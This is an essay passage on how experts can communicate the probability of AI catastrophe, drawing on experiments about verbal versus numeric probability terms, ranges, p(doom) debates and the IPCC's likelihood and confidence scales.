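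*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how well models translate numbers into words. Nine models were given lists of probabilities from simulated forecasts and chose from the IPCC's seven likelihood terms. GPT-5.4 always chose the same term for the same input, and its choices were on average only 8 percentage points from the terms' reference values. The other models were much less accurate. All nine tended to choose terms that overstated the probability, although GPT-5.4 did so by only about one point. This seems to conflict with the finding that readers will underestimate what a model means, but that experiment compared models with ordinary readers, whereas this one compared them with the IPCC's official definitions.

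The models were worse at describing how uncertain a forecast was. They mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", whatever the spread of the probabilities. If they treat credal intervals the same way, they could summarize "9 to 11%" and "1 to 20%" in the same words. But the test was a little unfair, because even its most spread-out forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a model had good reason not to call any of them "completely uncertain". The experiment therefore doesn't show how well models describe really wide ranges.

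A model's own hedges are also an unreliable guide to its confidence. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, converted models' hedges into numbers using pooled human ratings of 115 uncertainty expressions. The numbers gave some indication of whether the model's answer was correct in seven of eight tests, but did worse than chance in the eighth, which tested GPT-4o on school mathematics problems. So if a chatbot describes its own p(doom) as "fairly unlikely", it may not mean what a person would mean by the phrase.

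Rewriting often changes how certain a claim sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), Belem, Wu and colleagues had five models paraphrase scientific findings or rewrite them as news. Another model judged whether each new version expressed more or less certainty, and its judgements matched the human consensus better than a typical person's did. Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Gemini model changed the certainty in about 75% of their news versions. Most models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Larger models also changed it often, including Claude Opus 4.7, which did so in 56% of its news versions.

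Telling the models to preserve meaning and certainty and not to invent anything reduced the changes in news versions from 64% to 42% on average. It also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, which removes the overall bias. However, someone reading a single summary still cannot tell in which direction it is wrong.

A model that overstates certainty when summarizing a claim about a small risk could make the risk seem larger or smaller than the original claim did. It might turn "there is a small chance that AI causes a catastrophe" into "researchers warn of AI catastrophe", or "a catastrophe is unlikely" into "researchers do not expect a catastrophe". Belem and colleagues did not test claims with explicit probabilities. Still, a missing or altered "10%" is easier to catch by checking the original than a dropped "may". An analyst who expects people to read a summary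 should put the number in the same sentence as the event, the date and the conditions.

### One risk in four wordings

The LEAP experts' median of 10% for the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, assuming rapid AI progress, could appear in a report in any of these forms:

| Wording | What it is likely to convey |
|---|---|
| "If AI progresses rapidly, it is **unlikely** that it will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100." | About 20 to 30% on average, judging by the recent experiments, with large differences between readers. Attention goes to reasons why it won't happen, and the writer may seem to be contradicting someone. |
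| "If AI progresses rapidly, there is a **serious possibility** that it will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100." | Anything from 20 to 80%, if readers differ as much as Kent's board did. It sounds like a call for action. |
| "If AI progresses rapidly, there is a **small probability** that it will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100." | About 15% on average. Attention goes to the possibility that it will happen, but some readers may take "small" to mean negligible. |
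| "If AI progresses rapidly, there is a **small probability, about 10%,** that it will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100." | About 10% for most readers, with attention on the event. Readers who disagree with the figure can say so. |

The fourth wording is the best choice for most reports. Nobody has tested this exact sentence, but it combines the positive phrasing from Juanchich and colleagues' experiments with the format that worked best in Wintle and colleagues' study, a number in the text. Its weak point is the word "small", since a 10% chance of losing a tenth of humanity is small only as a probability. Writers worried about this can write "there is about a 10% chance" instead.

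## Giving readers a point or a range

An expert with a best guess of 8 percent and a range of 1 to 20 percent can report "8 percent", "1 to 20 percent" or "about 8 percent, plausibly 1 to 20". The single figure is easy to remember and compare, but it doesn't show how unsure the expert is. The range alone shows the uncertainty but not which values the expert thinks most likely. The combined version gives the best guess and the range in only a few more words. Many experts worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less, and psychologists have tested whether it does.

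### Trust in uncertain numbers

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and the rest read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Trust in the figure, on a seven-point scale, averaged 4.5 when it appeared alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal warning. The difference between 4.5 and 4.3 was not statistically significant. The range also left trust in the report's writers unchanged, while the verbal warning lowered it slightly.

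The third experiment compared giving a range with a point estimate to giving a range alone. Its 1,200 participants read a news story about a fall in unemployment. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" to the figure of 116,000 barely affected trust in the number, while giving the range alone lowered it by about half a point. Neither version reduced trust in the civil servants responsible. This favours writing "about 8 percent, plausibly 1 to 20" over giving only the range.

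The team also tested a range on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a story on unemployment. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and the statisticians as much as other readers did. In the pooled results of the team's four other experiments, giving a range with a point estimate slightly reduced trust in the number and had almost no effect on trust in its source. A small loss of trust in an uncertain number is reasonable. No format significantly increased trust, so an expert shouldn't expect to gain trust by stating uncertainty.

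In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain readers thought the number was. If people read AI estimates the same way, "7 to 9 percent" and "1 to 20 percent" might seem about equally uncertain to them. But the result may not carry over, because few people know what counts as a wide range for an unemployment figure, whereas most know that percentages run from 0 to 100. Labeling the uncertainty as high or low may also help. In two experiments in *Making sense of uncertainty*, laypeople grasped the general idea more easily with such labels, but they answered questions about specific outcomes better with numerical ranges.

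AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, concluded in its *Paper Summary* of work by van der Bles and colleagues that stating uncertainty to the public in numbers "is fine". That is a fair conclusion about official statistics, but van der Bles and colleagues ran their experiments on facts about the past and present, and they warn that people may struggle more with uncertainty about the future.

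"1 to 20 percent" is also an unusual kind of range because nobody will ever observe the probability of an AI catastrophe. If a forecaster predicts that two teams will score 30 to 60 points between them, by contrast, everyone can compare the range with the final total. Readers have to understand that the expert is unsure both whether the catastrophe will happen and how likely it is. Researchers have studied ranges around probabilities much less than ranges around quantities.

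### Following uncertain advice

People can trust an expert and still ignore the advice. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) measured whether people followed advice in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. In most of the studies, sports fans predicted the scores of upcoming games and then saw a statistical model's prediction, such as a combined total of 45 points for two teams. Some also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. The fans then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's, and earned a bonus if the submitted prediction was accurate.

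Participants chose the model's prediction about 3 percentage points more often when it came with an interval. The effect is small and was statistically significant in only five of the ten sports studies, but it is the opposite of what experts fear. It may occur because people can see from an interval when their own guess is unreasonable. A reader who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 60% can tell from "plausibly 1 to 20" that the expert considers 60% implausible, but can't tell that from "8 percent" alone.

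Other research suggests that people assume confident advisers know more, especially when they can't easily check the advice. This is a worry for forecasts of AI catastrophe, which nobody can check. In Gaertig and Simmons' studies, giving an interval had much the same effect whether or not people had seen the adviser's past results. But the fans knew the games would soon show who was right.

In 11 earlier studies with 4,806 people, the same two researchers tested reactions to uncertain advice separately from reactions to advisers who sounded unsure. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* reports that people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability. One tested sentence gave the Chicago Cubs a "57 percent chance" of winning, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better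 Than Overconfidence* (2020). Given these results, an expert on AI risk should avoid openings like "I really don't know, but maybe 8 percent".

In those studies, a single probability counted as uncertain advice. An expert who says "8 percent" is already admitting that they don't know whether the catastrophe will happen. The results therefore support giving a probability, but they don't show how people react when an expert gives a range instead of a single number.

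### Values inside the range

Someone who reads "1 to 20 percent" and treats every value as equally likely will get an average of 10.5 percent. Someone else may remember only the 20 percent or only the 1 percent. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found in three studies that people differ substantially in which values within a range they think are likely. Adding a best estimate made people more likely to see the distribution as roughly bell-shaped, with values near the middle most likely. Simple graphics reduced the differences between readers.

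These studies included ranges around probabilities as well as outcomes, and people interpreted the two similarly. This makes it more plausible that other findings about ranges apply to a probability range like "1 to 20 percent", though the similarity concerns how people picture the values, not how much they trust the expert.

The expert may not mean a bell shape. An expert with an imprecise credence doesn't consider any value in the range more likely than another, and one whose best guess is 8% doesn't think the most likely values are around 10.5%. Being good at math doesn't guarantee that a reader will interpret the range correctly. Dieckmann's team found that more numerate people were more likely to assume a bell shape, while *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* reports that highly numerate people were more prone to treat the values as about equally likely. The expert therefore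 has to say which interpretation is correct.

Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) also found, in two further studies reported in *Seeing What You Want to See*, that people's motivations affected which values they thought likely in an ambiguous range. According to van der Bles and colleagues, views on climate change and gun laws can have this effect. A bare range of 1 to 20% could leave a worried reader thinking of 20% and a sceptic thinking of 1%, each sure that the expert agrees. Adding a best guess of 8% makes both misreadings harder.

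### Officials

Vague estimates can mislead decision-makers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs put the chance of success at about 30% but told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance". He took this as encouraging. Yet many intelligence analysts avoid numbers because they fear a precise figure will look more scientific than it is and encourage officials to take risks.

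In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran an experiment with 407 national security officials, most of them senior military officers, and with members of the public. Participants read fictional proposals, such as a raid to free hostages, with intelligence assessments that used either words such as "likely" or the matching numbers, such as 65%.

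Numbers did not make the officials reckless. In one group of 199 officials, average support for the raid was 5.3 out of 7 with words and 4.5 with numbers, while support for waiting for more information was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with numbers. In another group of 208 officials, who judged three kinds of proposal, numbers made little difference overall. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that numbers do not make officials reckless than that numbers make them cautious.

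None of the officials saw a range, so the experiment supports "8 percent" over "unlikely" but doesn't show whether "8 percent" is better than "1 to 20 percent". It is also unclear what more caution would mean for AI, since an official who reads "8 percent" might hesitate either to approve a powerful new system or to restrict one.

When participants judged probabilities themselves, those who used percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of words, and the effect was largest among the least accurate participants. An analyst who writes "8 percent" may become too sure of it, which is another reason to work out the range first.

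### What rounding costs

A precise figure is only worth publishing if the precision contains information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Its 1,832 forecasters answered 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a broader category and measured how much this raised its Brier score, a penalty for inaccuracy.

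| Categories | Average increase in penalty, all forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, as in the American intelligence standard | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Three, such as low, medium and high | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236% |
| Two, such as likely and unlikely | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentage increases are so large partly because their penalties were often close to zero before rounding. With three categories, their median increase was 55%. For most forecasters, rounding to the seven official categories lost very little accuracy, while rounding to two or three lost a lot.

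The same calculation works for a single estimate. If 8% is the right credence, the expected Brier penalty for reporting it is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736, and reporting another figure adds the square of the difference. If an analyst says only "very unlikely", which officially means 5 to 20%, and readers take the midpoint of 12.5%, the penalty rises by about 3%. If they take the midpoint of "1 to 20 percent", 10.5%, it rises by less than 1%. It rises by about 20% for a reader who remembers only the 20%, and by about 7% for one who remembers only the 1%. A bare range therefore loses little accuracy unless readers fix on one end. Under the Brier score, 1% is a smaller error than 20% here, but a government deciding how much to spend on prevention might think it worse to underestimate the risk eightfold.

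Probably not all of this carries over to AI catastrophe. The tournament's forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and the researchers needed to know the outcomes to show that the precision was real. Nobody has a track record showing whether they can tell an 8% chance of AI catastrophe from a 9% one. Carlsmith's estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

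Decimal places are even harder to defend. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* gives a figure about five times the 3.38% in an essay by the same writer from about a year earlier, so the hundredths of a percent were useless to readers. Even in the tournament, about three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five percentage points.

The loss from very coarse categories is more likely to carry over to forecasts of AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, the sceptics started at 0.1% and the concerned experts at 25%, and a three-step scale would put both in its lowest category. Experts on AI risk should separate 0.1% from 1% and 1% from 10%, but they don't need to separate 8% from 9%.

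### The dispute over p(doom)

Some of the people most worried about AI dislike p(doom) figures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, set out five objections in a thread reprinted in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*:

- The probability depends on what people do, so a useful figure has to assume a particular course of action.
- Two people can give the same figure for completely different reasons.
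- Forcing a rough intuition into a number can distort a person's thinking.
- Most people have had no training in giving meaningful probabilities.
- In practice the figure works like a "weird astrological sign", a badge of identity that makes it harder to think about the underlying questions.

An expert can meet the first objection by stating the conditions, and the second by giving reasons. The third and fourth support giving a range. The post that reprints the thread argues that most people should say "somewhere between X and Y%", because a range implies no more precision than they have and avoids the confusion that words cause. The post also favors giving separate figures for the risk from building superintelligence soon with present techniques and for the overall risk. One commenter objected that future developers will use other techniques, and that people would quote the first figure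 as if it were the overall risk.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Commenters pointed out that this question is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify who would carry out the policy or whether cutting the risk to 10% would count as prevention. To settle that, people would have to discuss probabilities again.

Other commenters disagreed about whether numbers help. One avoids them because about half of any discussion is then about the number, and because two people who give the same figure may wrongly assume they agree. Another, who thinks about how to prevent AI takeover, needs estimates of how much each action would reduce the risk, and thought it would be "crazy" never to give an overall figure. The second commenter's case is stronger for people choosing between projects, since they can't compare the benefits without at least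 a rough idea of the probabilities.

The case for single numbers is that they are quick to compare. *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives the example of asking an employee of an AI company for a figure. If the answer is 80%, the conversation can go straight to what the employee should do about it. If it is below 1%, the two people first need to discuss why. It takes longer to tell who is more worried from two ranges, such as 1 to 20% and 0.5 to 40%. The essay recommends the number only as a way to start a conversation about reasons, and says it is of little use between people who already know the arguments.

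The essay also illustrates Yudkowsky's fifth objection. Its writer assumes that someone whose estimate is below 1% probably doesn't know the arguments or is "maybe dumb in some ways". But the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment debated AI risk for eight weeks, and their median estimate was still far below 1% at the end. Anyone who uses a person's estimate to decide whether to take them seriously would dismiss these sceptics without hearing their reasons.

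Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has refused to give an interviewer a figure. He said he wasn't confident in his answer and that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. He has also publicly estimated the risk of extinction at 10% or more. These positions are compatible, because a person can be confident that a risk is at least 10% without having a best guess.

### Ranges that are never wrong

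Critics say wide ranges let experts avoid ever being wrong. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, found some support for this in four experiments on forecasts of floods and volcanic eruptions. People judged a forecast correct if the result fell anywhere in the range, even at its edge, and gave little weight to how far the result was from the "most likely" value. A forecaster who wants to look accurate therefore has a reason to widen the range.

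An expert who gives a range of probabilities can later choose which end to emphasize. After a catastrophe, someone who said "1 to 20%" can say they warned of a 20% chance. If nothing happens, they can say they always allowed for 1%. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser describe a similar practice, "elastic redefinition", in which analysts who use vague words reinterpret their estimates afterwards to deflect criticism.

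A best guess makes this harder, because the expert has named one figure in advance. Best guesses can also be scored over many questions, while no simple rule can properly score a range. But a single event can't refute "8 percent" either, and nobody will score forecasts of extinction, so other people need something they can check sooner.

An expert can say in advance what evidence would change the estimate, and by how much, so that readers can later check whether it changed as promised. Suppose the best guess is 8%, and the expert sees a 30% chance that a planned safety test will go badly. If a bad result would raise the estimate to 15%, a good result has to lower it to 5%, because 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 5% = 8%. If the expert would instead stay at 8% after a good result, their estimate after the test would average 10.1%, so 8% is not their real best guess.

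A wide range can still be honest. If the evidence can't rule out either 1% or 20%, a narrower range would mislead people more than a wide one.

### A reporting template

The team, the test and all the numbers in this example are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | AI systems permanently take power from nearly all of humanity |
| Date | By the end of 2050 |
| Condition | Governments agree no new international limits on AI development |
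| Best guess | 8%, the average of our uncertainty |
| Range | 1 to 20% |
| Meaning of the range | Our team's joint view of which probabilities the evidence allows. We consider values near 8% more likely than values near either end. |
| Why not lower | An estimate below 1% would require confidence that developers can detect dangerous goals in an AI system, and they can't yet do this reliably. |
| Why not higher | An estimate above 20% would require several safeguards to fail together, and we see too little evidence that they would. |
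| What would change it | In 2027, outside evaluators will test whether leading AI systems hide dangerous abilities. We see a 30% chance that they find this. Our best guess would then rise to 15%, and otherwise it would fall to 5%. |
| Next update | January 2028 |

A team with no best guess should write "none" in that row, say under "Meaning of the range" that the evidence doesn't favour any value in the range, and describe how the test would change its two ends.

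For a summary or a press release, the team could write: "If governments agree to no new international limits on AI development, we think there is about an 8% chance, plausibly 1 to 20%, that AI systems will permanently take power from nearly all of humanity by the end of 2050."

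## What the IPCC's scales offer AI risk assessment

An AI team that puts the probability of a catastrophe at "about 8%, plausibly 1 to 20%" hasn't told readers how good its evidence is or whether other experts agree. Reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) give this information with a confidence scale, which rates how well the evidence and expert agreement support a finding. They use it alongside a likelihood scale, which assigns numerical ranges to probability words.

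### Evidence first, probability last

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out a procedure for reaching each rating. They suggest that authors write down their own views before any group discussion, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. The team then works through these steps:

1. Rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is most robust when several independent lines of good research point the same way.
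2. Rate the agreement as low, medium or high.
3. If the ratings allow it, combine them into a level of confidence.
4. If the team can also quantify the uncertainty, and has high or very high confidence in the finding, give a probability or a likelihood term.
5. Explain the ratings in the chapter, in what the IPCC calls a traceable account.

IPCC authors often have to stop before giving a level of confidence or a probability. They can give either when evidence is robust and agreement is high. If only one of those conditions holds, they do so "when possible". With limited evidence and low agreement, they publish only their ratings of evidence and agreement. They do the same if the processes behind an outcome are poorly known or can't be measured. There is no explicit rule for three of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement, including medium evidence with medium agreement.

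| Scale | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Likelihood | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likelihood | Likely | 66–100% |
| Likelihood | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likelihood | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Likelihood | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Likelihood | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Confidence | Very low, low, medium, high, very high | A judgement of the evidence and agreement, with no numerical value |

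The likelihood ranges overlap because most terms set a limit in only one direction. An outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors who can show only that a probability is at least 66% can write "likely" without showing that it is below 90%. The overlap also keeps opposite statements consistent, because if one outcome is likely, the alternatives share at most about a third of the probability, so each is unlikely.

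This design has a serious drawback for assessing AI catastrophe. A team whose range is 1 to 20% can only write "unlikely", because 20% is too high for "very unlikely". But that term covers everything from 0 to 33%, so it would be equally correct for a one-in-a-billion chance. None of the terms for improbable outcomes sets a minimum of 1%, though people often argue about whether the risk is at least that high. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range to a likelihood term when authors have enough information for one, and AI teams have even more reason to prefer it.

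### How authors have used the scales

*Confident, likely, or both* (Janzwood, 2020) counted the uncertainty terms in three IPCC special reports from 2018 and 2019, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on oceans and ice. Confidence terms made up 79%, 94% and 98.5% of these terms in the three summaries for policymakers. Likelihood terms were rare outside physical climate science. In the report on 1.5°C, 71% of them came from one chapter, which had 42% of the report's physical science authors. Physical scientists often work with models that produce probabilities, while researchers who study policy or social change usually have nothing comparable. Most research on AI catastrophe is closer to the study of policy or social change.

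Findings with weak support were fairly common in the chapters but almost disappeared from the summaries, which far more people read. Janzwood also interviewed 14 authors and IPCC officials, who said this happened because space was short and governments had to approve the text. One author imagined a government responding to a low-confidence finding by asking, "why are you telling us about it?" If an AI panel did the same, its summary might cover the harms that researchers understand best and leave out extinction.

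Authors also applied the terms inconsistently. One chapter of the land report said that changes in crops and land use "will likely be necessary", apparently using "likely" in its everyday sense. Some teams wrote their sections first and added the uncertainty terms later. Interviewees mostly blamed a lack of time, since most authors do IPCC work on top of their normal jobs.

*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 survey that asked IPCC authors how they would apply the scales and found larger departures from the guidance. Among physical scientists, 81% said they always or very frequently followed the guidance, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered, so their figure is imprecise.

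The survey also asked which level of confidence the authors would assign to different combinations of evidence and agreement, with "none" as an option. For the weakest combination, low evidence and low agreement, the guidance calls for assigning none, but only 12% chose that option. Most of the authors would therefore break the rule that should stop them from overstating what they know about poorly understood dangers.

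Kause and colleagues then gave the authors likelihood terms paired with levels of confidence and asked for the matching probability ranges. For "likely", 50% of the answers fell inside the official range when the term came with high confidence, and 18% did when it came with medium confidence. For "very unlikely", the figures were 42% and 20%. The test was strict, because an answer of 60 to 90% for "likely" counted as wrong even though the boundaries are fuzzy under the guidance. But the respondents were writing the reports, and ordinary readers, who interpret these terms as closer to 50% than intended, probably wouldn't do better. The scale is also easy to misremember. The article reporting the survey gives "exceptionally unlikely" as 0–10% in one place, when the correct range is 0–1%.

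### Two scales that run together

IPCC authors disagree about how the confidence and likelihood scales relate. Most of Janzwood's interviewees thought likelihood terms express the result of a model or statistical analysis, while confidence terms express how far to trust the finding. Others treated the scales as two ways of expressing the same thing, one with numbers and one without. One author said that "very confident" and "very likely" represent similar levels of trust.

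An example shows why this matters. Suppose a climate model puts the chance of some abrupt change at 5%. An author thinks the model is 70% likely to be sound, and would put the chance at 30% if it were not. Someone who keeps the scales apart could write "very unlikely (medium confidence)", using the model's 5%. Someone who treats them as interchangeable would include the doubts about the model in the probability:

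0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% = 12.5%

This is too high for "very unlikely", so the second author would write "unlikely". The two authors have the same beliefs, but a reader would think the first considers the change less probable.

The authors whom Kause and colleagues surveyed seem to have made a similar adjustment. When a term came with medium instead of high confidence, they gave ranges with both ends closer to 50%. That's a reasonable way to read a doubtful estimate, but it makes it hard to predict what probability a reader will infer. If an AI report called extinction "very unlikely (low confidence)", some readers might think of 2% and others of 25%.

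Janzwood suggests that authors use likelihood terms only for results from models or statistics in which they have high confidence, and state separately how confident they are in the finding itself. In 2017, Katharine Mach and colleagues made a more radical proposal, which was to abolish the confidence scale and turn the ratings of evidence and agreement into five levels of scientific understanding. This would suit AI better, because readers would be less likely to mistake "limited understanding" for a low probability than they would "low confidence".

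Governments can also bargain over precise terms. They must approve IPCC summaries line by line, and *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, describes the 2021 approval meeting for the first part of the Sixth Assessment Report. The Saudi delegation objected to the word "unequivocally" and argued that "dominant" was not an official IPCC term. According to the chapter, the delegation used such demands to slow the meeting and raise doubts about statements that were hard to quantify. German delegates, by contrast, asked why some findings had uncertainty terms at all rather than being stated as fact. Governments that host large AI companies would have similar reasons to dispute the wording of a report on AI.

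### The Seventh Assessment Report

The IPCC kept the 2010 guidance for the Sixth Assessment Report so that readers could compare that report with the Fifth. Work on the Seventh has begun with the same guidance. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), prepared for an IPCC workshop that February, still cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. One aim of the workshop was to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen the IPCC's methods, including its assessments of uncertainty.

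A thorough revision of the scales would now come late. Experts at the December 2024 planning meeting discussed twelve topics that cut across the whole report, and uncertainty language was not among them, according to an IPCC summary (2025). The IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the physical science volume's first draft for 10 August to 2 October 2026, so new scales would reach the volume's authors after they had rated many of their findings.

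*Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, by Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, describes the framework as challenging to apply. The team includes Michael Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 note. According to Skea and colleagues, the paper outlines opportunities to supplement the guidance with more detailed advice for particular kinds of evidence. Anyone copying the scales for AI should expect similar difficulties.

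### When the ice sheets might collapse

Rapid loss of the polar ice sheets is the closest parallel in climate science to an AI catastrophe, because it would do enormous damage, researchers poorly understand the processes that would cause it, and no one has observed it. The IPCC has changed how it reports this danger.

In its Fourth Assessment Report (2007), the IPCC left rapid changes in ice flow out of its sea-level projections because it could not assess them well enough. It said so in the text, but a planner who looked only at the projected range would have missed the danger. As *Uncertainty* points out, a sea wall built for the middle of a range is very different from one built for the top.

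Under the 2010 guidance, authors should report on the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, since an improbable event can still matter a great deal if it is severe or irreversible. They should describe these extremes with numbers where they can and in words where they cannot. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest rating causes and effects separately, because authors may be very unsure whether an ice sheet will collapse but quite sure what would follow if it did.

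The Sixth Assessment Report, for example, projects a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, relative to the 1995–2014 average, if emissions are very high. It adds that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, and 5 metres by 2150, "cannot be ruled out" because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets. The report assigns these higher figures low confidence and no likelihood term. They draw partly on a formal survey of experts, so the IPCC had probabilities available but did not trust them enough to adopt them as its own.

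The report treats the main system of Atlantic currents in much the same way. In an earlier sentence, which Kause and colleagues used in their survey, the IPCC called an abrupt collapse this century "very unlikely" with high confidence. In the Sixth Assessment Report, it had only medium confidence that no abrupt collapse would happen before 2100, and it gave no likelihood term. It was surer about the consequences, writing that a collapse would very likely cause abrupt shifts in regional weather.

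This approach gives planners a specific bad case to consider, even when its probability is unknown. The owner of a coastal nuclear power station can check whether the station would survive a 2-metre rise in sea level. An AI panel could likewise describe how AI systems might take control of critical infrastructure, what would follow, and what the warning signs would be, even if its members could not agree on a probability.

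Ice-sheet collapse is only partly comparable to AI catastrophe. Scientists know how much ice there is, can measure how fast it is moving, and have geological evidence of past collapses, so they can estimate the size of the bad case even when they cannot say how likely it is. For AI, experts disagree about whether the bad case is possible and how bad it would be. The phrase "cannot be ruled out" also conveys very little about probability, since a sceptic who puts AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned expert who puts it at 20% could both use it.

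### One AI catastrophe claim, step by step

AI assessments have so far mostly used ordinary words to describe likelihood. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that some experts consider loss of control over AI implausible, some consider it likely, and some see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. This is an honest account of the disagreement, and the IPCC guidance also allows authors to describe a range of views when they can't agree on one. But readers can't tell how many experts hold each view, what probability "modest" stands for, or how good the evidence is.

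The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment used the claim that AI will cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. This claim can illustrate what the IPCC procedure would add.

A team would start by rating the evidence, which consists of theoretical arguments, forecasts, comparisons with earlier extinctions, and tests of AI systems much less powerful than the ones people fear. There are no past cases and no trusted model of the risk. The literature is large, but most of it bears only indirectly on the claim, so the team would probably rate the evidence as limited.

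In the experiment, the sceptics' and the concerned experts' median estimates were still more than a hundredfold apart after eight weeks of discussion, so agreement was clearly low. The procedure therefore stops at step 2, and the team may write only "limited evidence, low agreement". It may not call the catastrophe "unlikely", even though the median member of each group thought it was.

The team might try a formal survey of experts, which the guidance allows as a basis for likelihood terms. But the team would still need high confidence in the result, which depends heavily on who takes part. The median would be close to 0.1% for a panel of mostly sceptics and perhaps 20% for a panel of mostly concerned experts. The guidance provides no way to decide which panel is right.

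The team could also choose a weaker claim. Evidence and agreement ratings apply to a particular finding, so changing the finding can change the ratings, as these examples show. The ratings are illustrative.

| Finding | Evidence | Agreement | What the team may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | Limited | Low | The two ratings only |
| The probability of this is below one third | Limited | High, though not unanimous | A level of confidence, if the team can justify one |
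| People will have strong incentives to build highly capable AI that makes plans | Medium | High | A level of confidence, or a likelihood term if confidence is high |

The team could agree on the second finding because it is such a weak claim. Most of Janzwood's interviewees converted ratings into confidence by a fixed scheme, in which limited evidence with high agreement becomes medium confidence. The team could then report medium confidence that the probability is below one third. Many readers would find that reassuring, even though it allows for a 30% chance of extinction, which would be an emergency. An AI panel under pressure to agree might well produce a statement like this, which would be worse than admitting disagreement.

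The third finding is more useful. It is close to one of the six premises in Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, and he and the superforecasters nearly agreed on that premise. They disagreed much more about whether an AI disaster would grow until nearly all of humanity had lost power. If a team rates each premise separately, as the guidance recommends for findings that depend on other findings, readers can see which premises are widely accepted and which one needs more research.

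### What to copy and what to leave

An obvious objection to using the IPCC's scales for AI is that AI researchers lack what climate scientists have: more than a century of measurements, a shared physical theory, and dozens of teams that run their models under the same conditions so that everyone can compare the results. AI researchers have no accepted model of how a catastrophe would happen, and the systems they study may be obsolete before a panel has finished assessing them.

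This is a good reason not to use the likelihood scale, but a much weaker reason not to rate evidence and agreement. The IPCC uses those ratings where numbers are missing, and many of its authors work on subjects, such as policy and behaviour, that also lack comparable models. Skea and colleagues note that climate researchers have no widely used framework for combining empirical studies in the way they combine models. An AI panel that rated its evidence "limited" would accurately inform readers of the field's weakness.

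*Uncertainty*, a critique from the social sciences, argues that when every key finding needs a rating, knowledge that is hard to rate is left out of the key findings. One of Kause and colleagues' respondents asked how anyone could state the likelihood that mainstream economics is right. Much of the risk from AI also depends on what people choose to do, such as whether companies race each other or governments intervene. A panel could state these choices as conditions and rate what would follow from each, but it would need to present the conditions as prominently as the ratings.

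Agreement is harder to rate for AI than for climate. Climate scientists publish mostly in academic journals, and it is fairly clear who the relevant experts are. Research on AI risk is spread across company reports, preprints and online essays, and many skilled AI researchers know little about the arguments about catastrophe. An AI panel should therefore say whose agreement it is rating. It could rate agreement separately among people who build AI systems, people who study their safety, and forecasters with good track records.

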